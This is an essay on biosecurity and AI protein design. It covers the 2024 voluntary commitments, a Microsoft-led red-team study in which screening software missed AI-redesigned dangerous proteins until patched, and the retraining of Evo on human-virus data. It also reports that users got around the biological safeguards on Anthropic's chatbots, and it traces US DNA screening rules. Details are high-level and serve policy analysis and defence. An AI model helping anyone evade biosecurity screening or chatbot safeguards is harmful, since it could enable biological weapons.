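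None of the published questions was about whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and answers to such a question would have measured opinion, not danger. The comment also came from people close to the statement. Curtis helped draft the statement, and Jeffrey Gray, another drafter, endorsed the comment.

Curtis and colleagues acknowledge the central problem, a "current lack of empirical evidence regarding the actual risks" of computational research. They use this to argue against heavy restrictions. But it is just as strong an argument against the claim that the benefits "far" outweigh the risks, because nobody can know the margin is wide without good evidence about the risks. Curtis and colleagues also propose that developers commit to an evaluation plan before building a model, which would help by making it harder to adjust the test to suit the result.

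### The repair of the screening software

The most informative experiment tested DNA synthesis screening, the safeguard the statement relies on most. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who was organising the October 2023 summit with Baker, Stuart and Frances Arnold, began the work with his colleague Bruce Wittmann to give participants a concrete case. Their team's paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), reported that screening software had missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* says that Baker helped with the original case, but he is not an author of the paper.

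The team told the people who could fix the problem before telling everyone else, as security researchers do with software flaws. In Microsoft Research's *More AI-resilient biosecurity with the Paraphrase Project* (2025), Wittmann recalls that the major screening platforms had a first fix within a week or two. The team then checked whether the fixes worked on a wider range of proteins. Around July 2024, it briefed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members could adopt the improved software. Deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and two years.

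According to The Tech, the repaired software caught almost all the potentially hazardous sequences. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Efforts are being made to increase biosecurity* (2025) that the repairs worked in the cases tested but did not solve the problem in general. James Diggans, an author of the study and chair of the consortium's board, would like to see such a test every six months, because the design tools used in the study were already two years old when the paper appeared.

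Researchers are still working on the remaining gap. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) returns to the weaknesses of checking orders by their sequence. *Beyond sequence similarity*, also from 2026, proposes that screeners try to predict what a protein would do as well as checking what it resembles. The proposal is a research plan rather than a tool companies can install.

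The *Science* study may also make the danger look greater than it was. The team never made the redesigned proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. The software fails when it misses an order, but the protein in that order may do nothing. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues studied this question in the laboratory, using harmless proteins as stand-ins, in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*.

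The researchers then had to decide how much to reveal. *Science* rejected their first submission because it was too vague for others to reproduce, The Tech reports. Under a compromise described in *When AI Meets Biology* (Horvitz, 2025), the sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that sorts them into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access give their identity, affiliation and purpose, a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement. IBBIS can release material more widely once the risk has fallen.

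This puts the statement's policy on openness into practice, and it was expensive because the team gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. Valencia saw the secrecy as further evidence that the defence was weak. He has a point, but keeping the details from attackers while sharing them with people who can improve the software seems better than publishing everything or sharing nothing.

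Some secrecy also makes warnings less persuasive. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, another author, says that signatories she spoke to in January 2025 found the study more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained data. Scientists who suspect that safety is an excuse for withholding methods are unlikely to change their minds without seeing the evidence.

The results are mixed for the statement. Commitment 3, the promise to buy only from companies that screen, protects less than it appears to, because a provider could follow industry practice and still miss dangerous orders. The results are much more favorable to commitment 4, the promise to help improve screening. Horvitz and Wittmann, who are signatories, and Diggans and Alexanian, who are supporters, worked together to look for gaps in screening through secure exercises and help close them, as the drafters had suggested. They had begun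 before the statement existed, so their work can't be credited to it.

When the statement came out in March 2024, Horvitz and Wittmann already knew about the gap in screening, but the wider industry would not hear of it for another four months. Keeping quiet was the responsible choice while companies repaired their software. However, many people probably signed the statement without knowing how easily screening could fail. Wittmann regards screening as one of many defences that are needed, a point that critics of voluntary promises take further.

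### Design tools and general AI models

All this evidence is about tools that design or analyse biological molecules. Much of the concern in 2026 is over the chatbots and other general AI models that worried Amodei. The National Academies left these models out of their study, except as a possible future way to operate biological tools.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds produced much stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when a leading AI model helped them. Someone with a plan is still far from having a weapon, but the trials are direct evidence that general models can help people who lack expertise. That evidence doesn't extend to protein design tools like RFdiffusion, and the National Academies' fairly reassuring findings don't extend to chatbots.

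Chatbots can also refuse dangerous requests, a safeguard that does not suit protein models, but this safeguard can fail. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that people had got around the biological safeguards on its models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. They were "working scientists", and the company did not claim that they meant harm. The distinction between chatbots and protein models is also becoming less clear, according to slides from the Asia Centre for Health Security (2026).

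Curtis and colleagues noted in 2024 that a general model could write the code that runs a design tool, so a person would no longer need the skill to operate it. They doubted that this would help a knowledgeable attacker much, citing a test in which GPT-4 had mostly repeated existing tutorials and added mistakes. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and today's models can carry out long software tasks on their own, so that test is weak evidence about the risk now. To keep the promise to assess how design software works with other technologies, a developer would now need to test a new tool with a capable AI agent operating it, as well as with a human expert.

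## The case against voluntary promises, and what followed

The fullest criticism of the statement was *AI and biosecurity*, which Doni Bloomfield, Jaspreet Pannu, Tom Inglesby and seven colleagues published in *Science* in August 2024. They called the statement "a crucial first step", and two of them, Inglesby and Anita Cicero, had already endorsed it as supporters. But they thought voluntary commitments "cannot stand alone" and asked governments to require tests of the most advanced biological AI models before release.

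Mark Dybul, who led a 2023 report on AI and biosecurity for the think tank Helena, had taken the same position at the launch, endorsing the statement while asking for government rules. Neither he nor Bloomfield's group thought the signatories were wrong to make the promises, so the dispute is largely about whether the promises are enough.

### Why good intentions might fail

Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that developers will assess their own models well. Academics are under pressure to publish quickly, people who build models often lack expertise in biosecurity, and the field has no standard way to evaluate the risk.

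The pressure to publish is the hardest of these problems for a voluntary scheme to solve. If a signatory spends three months testing her model, a rival who has not signed may publish first. A rule that binds everyone removes that disadvantage, at least within one country. Lack of expertise is easier to fix, since a developer can consult specialists, as the statement recommends.

The lack of standard tests is a problem for governments too, because requiring an evaluation by law doesn't ensure that a good one exists. Bloomfield's group proposed that officials work with experts in machine learning, infectious disease, ethics and biosecurity to build a set of tests and update it often. They would set the thresholds in advance, and evaluators would use harmless stand-ins where a direct test would be dangerous. A public body has more reason to pay for this work than any single laboratory does,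 but in 2024 the project was still only a plan.

The authors also point out that governments do not rely on scientists' voluntary agreements alone to protect people in experiments or to keep live Ebola virus contained. The comparison is fair about motives, since scientists who handle Ebola are presumably as well-meaning as protein designers. But the evidence of danger is weaker for AI, because Ebola is known to kill, whereas the authors concede that biological models "may not be able to substantially contribute" to creating a pandemic pathogen today. They want oversight now because the ingredients of a much more dangerous model, including good data on what makes pathogens harmful, may already exist or soon will.

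### Which models the rule would cover

Under the proposal, a US federal agency could require an independent evaluation before release, and impose safety measures if necessary, for two kinds of model:

- models trained with very large computing resources, for example more than 10²⁶ operations, on very large quantities of biological sequence or structure data;
- models trained with less computation on especially sensitive data that are not widely available, such as new data linking the genetics of potential pandemic viruses to their traits.

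That computing threshold is a thousand times the one for biological models in Biden's executive order. It would probably have covered no protein design tool that existed then, so the proposal's practical effect would come mostly from its criterion about sensitive data. RFdiffusion, which was trained on protein structures that anyone can download, would have met neither criterion, so Baker could have accepted the whole proposal without withdrawing the tool.

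The rule would apply to companies as well as universities, whoever paid for the research. Officials would start from "a presumption toward openness" and restrict access only if the test results justified it.

A national law would still miss many models. Bloomfield and colleagues looked at 59 publications describing biological models and found that 42% had no author in the United States. An American law would reach more of the largest models, since 18 of the 20 trained with the most computation involved an American author. The researchers want other governments to adopt similar rules, but say that the leading countries should not wait for everyone to agree.

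### The reply from open science

Baker and Church had already partly answered this criticism by arguing that protein design tools are specialised and so should be easier to manage than AI in general. A specialised tool does give its developer fewer uses to worry about, but the one thing it does well may be dangerous. Bloomfield's group points out that a model able to design a harmless virus for gene therapy might also help someone design a harmful one.

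A better objection is that compulsory review would hamper open science, because it brings delay and paperwork that a large company can absorb more easily than a doctoral student can. Bloomfield's group takes this seriously and wants enough funding for reviewers to work fast. The group also says that trying to control "a vast swath of AI research" would probably do more harm than good.

That concession addresses most of the worry about rules that cover too much, but the proposal would also let regulators change the definition of a covered model as the technology develops. A protein designer might reasonably wonder where an agency with that power would stop. A fixed definition, however, would miss small but capable models such as GEMME.

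Critics who say voluntary promises are not enough have the better argument. The objections from open science apply to broad or slow rules, and Bloomfield's group wanted neither. It is less clear how much their rule would achieve, because it is acceptable only if it is narrow, and a narrow rule would miss some dangerous models.

### How much DNA screening can do

The critics also cite Baker and Church's editorial as an example of the view that a digital design is harmless by itself, so controlling DNA synthesis is enough. Bloomfield and colleagues strongly support mandatory screening, which no country legally required when they published. But they don't believe screening is enough on its own, because a skilled and determined person might get past it. The 2025 study in which screening software missed many redesigned proteins strengthened their case.

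The weaker the DNA checkpoint is, the more safety depends on the models and who has them.

### What the signatories did next

Ten months after the launch, Rosetta Commons and its partners held the Responsible Biodesign Workshop in Washington. Scientists, policymakers and people from industry met for four sessions, including one on how to carry out the commitments and another on regulation at the point where a digital design becomes a physical product, according to Rosetta Commons.

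The organisers then published recommended actions for scientists, policy specialists and funders. According to *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, these focus on making DNA screening resilient to AI, assessing the risks and benefits of design tools, and creating forums where scientists and policy specialists can keep talking. The signatories had already said ten months earlier that the benefits outweigh the risks, but the organisers were still asking for an assessment of both.

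The workshop is decent evidence that people were keeping the commitments to meet and to improve screening. It can't show whether groups tested their models before releasing them, and there is little public information about that. EvolutionaryScale's filtering and testing of ESM3-open is a good example of what the statement asks for.

The case of Evo, a genome model that the signatories Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu helped to create, is less reassuring. Its developers left out of the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. They then published the model weights, as academics normally do. Bloomfield and colleagues, three of whom had worked on Evo, report that within weeks other scientists had retrained the model on data about viruses that infect humans.

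The viruses belonged to a harmless family, and the Evo team had broken no promise, because it posted its paper in late February 2024, before the statement came out. But the precaution had not lasted long, so a developer who removes dangerous data and then releases the weights also has to consider what data other people could put back, and how easily. RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN also predate the statement, so their release can't show whether Baker's institute has kept its promises since.

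A fair test of compliance would be whether signatories assessed each model they released after March 2024 before releasing it. Simply counting how many biological AI models have safeguards would mix signatories with developers who had promised nothing, and old models with new ones. It would also treat every model without safeguards as a failure, although the statement calls for limits only where a developer has found a meaningful risk and can't resolve it.

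### The first screening rules

The US government moved faster on DNA than on AI models. On 29 April 2024, seven weeks after the statement, the White House science office issued a framework that made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that grant holders were to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers who followed the framework's rules. Commitment 3 of the statement, to buy from providers that screen, was becoming an obligation for signatories with federal grants. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the replacement took eighteen months.

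Screening has also been slow to spread voluntarily, and the Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) explains why. A company that screens pays for the checks, but everyone benefits, and competitors that skip them can charge less. According to the institute's model, screening reduces risk very little when only a few companies do it, but the benefit grows quickly once more than 50 or 60% take part. The institute wants at least 80% of companies to screen by 2030. That is harder to reach than the International Gene Synthesis Consortium's roughly 80% share of the industry might suggest, because the target counts individual companies, and about 200 make gene-length DNA.

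Cost is becoming a weaker excuse for not screening. The institute cites a study in which checking a customer with the help of AI cost $1.18, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer. It also cites a British estimate that every pound spent on compulsory screening would save society £3.50, though this estimate deserves some caution because it depends on the chance that screening prevents a pandemic.

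In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Commerce Department to write binding regulations. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, every gene synthesis provider selling to American customers would have to screen, and the government would check compliance through audits and adversarial tests. The maximum civil penalties would be $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill (2026).

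### The June 2026 letter

Supporters of mandatory screening published an open letter to legislators late on 3 June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised it. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology counted 69 signers in its newsletter that week (2026), and more people signed later.

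The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) asked Congress to require screening for orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, and for the equipment that makes them. Suppliers would check the sequence and the customer before shipping, and would record orders and sequences so that investigators could trace a threat that passed the first check. The signers wanted Congress to act that session, and asked states to consider requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

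Their argument about AI is fairly restrained. They write that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, but that the evidence about present-day threats is "genuinely mixed". They expect lack of knowledge to hold attackers back less than it has so far. They also write that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", which helps to explain the range of signatories. These include Baker, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, as well as Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who regards AI as a normal technology.

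Many people involved with the 2024 statement also signed, including Inglesby, Dybul, Horvitz, Jaime Yassif and Claire Qureshi, one of the ten drafters. Emily Leproust and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience were among several signers from companies that would have to obey the new law.

The 2024 commitments bind only DNA buyers who chose to sign them. The 2026 proposal would bind sellers, so customers who had not signed would face the same checks as those who had. It also covers benchtop machines and recordkeeping, both of which Baker and Church had asked for and the commitments had left out. On DNA, the letter is closer to Baker's position than the statement is.

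The signers ask for nothing on the release of AI models, and they do not mention evaluation before release, access controls or the publication of weights. Inglesby, who wants compulsory evaluations, and Baker, who has warned against overly restrictive AI regulation, could therefore both sign the letter without settling their disagreement. The letter was also easy for the AI executives to sign because it asked Congress to regulate DNA manufacturers, not AI companies. This doesn't make the executives insincere, since the DNA manufacturers wanted the law too.

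In an interview for *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation called compulsory screening "noncontroversial" and said he hoped the letter would help pass the Cotton-Klobuchar bill. Three weeks later, Senator Jon Ossoff cited the letter when he wrote to the White House science office about screening and traceability (Ossoff, 2026).

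### The November policy and the unfinished bills

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 framework with a new policy, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under approved conditions. A researcher who violates the policy can lose her funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against her whole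 institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

For many American signatories, this gives a definite meaning to the "industry-standard" screening in commitment 3. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) explains that NIST will set the standard and test against it, whereas the old framework relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances. Officials will also publish a list of approved suppliers, which buyers need to comply with the rule. The Institute for Progress had argued in June against public lists of companies that screen, because bad actors could use them to see which companies to avoid.

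The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. A future president can also change the policy, and NIST will do its part only if it has the funds. Wang (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer who signed the June letter, sees the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress but is unsure that the money will come.

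Only Congress can close the gap for private buyers, and it had not done so by mid-November. A second bill to make screening compulsory, H.R. 10197, reached the House on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, as PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records. NTI urged the sponsors to merge it with the Senate bill and aim for enactment early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

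A third bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, has advanced further in Congress, passing from the House to the Senate on 21 July 2026, according to BillTrack50. It supports voluntary standards, and the House Science Committee recommends it in a summary as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation".

In June 2026, other governments had plans for mandatory screening, but none had a mandate in force. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act, which otherwise mostly loosens regulation, included screening. The Institute for Progress reports that Britain had named compulsory screening a priority and New Zealand had introduced legislation. American rules may affect foreign companies before any of these plans do. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep their access to American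 customers. The institute knows of a German supplier that has already bought a better screening tool for this reason. China matters more than Germany here because it has about a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA.

The November policy and the pending screening bills concern the manufacture of DNA, so commitment 5, the promise to evaluate protein design software, remains voluntary. Some of the strongest advocates of screening also doubt that it will stay effective. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) welcomed the new policy on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security. But they wrote that advances in technology could make screening less robust than they had hoped, and that they were prepared to move their effort elsewhere if that happened.
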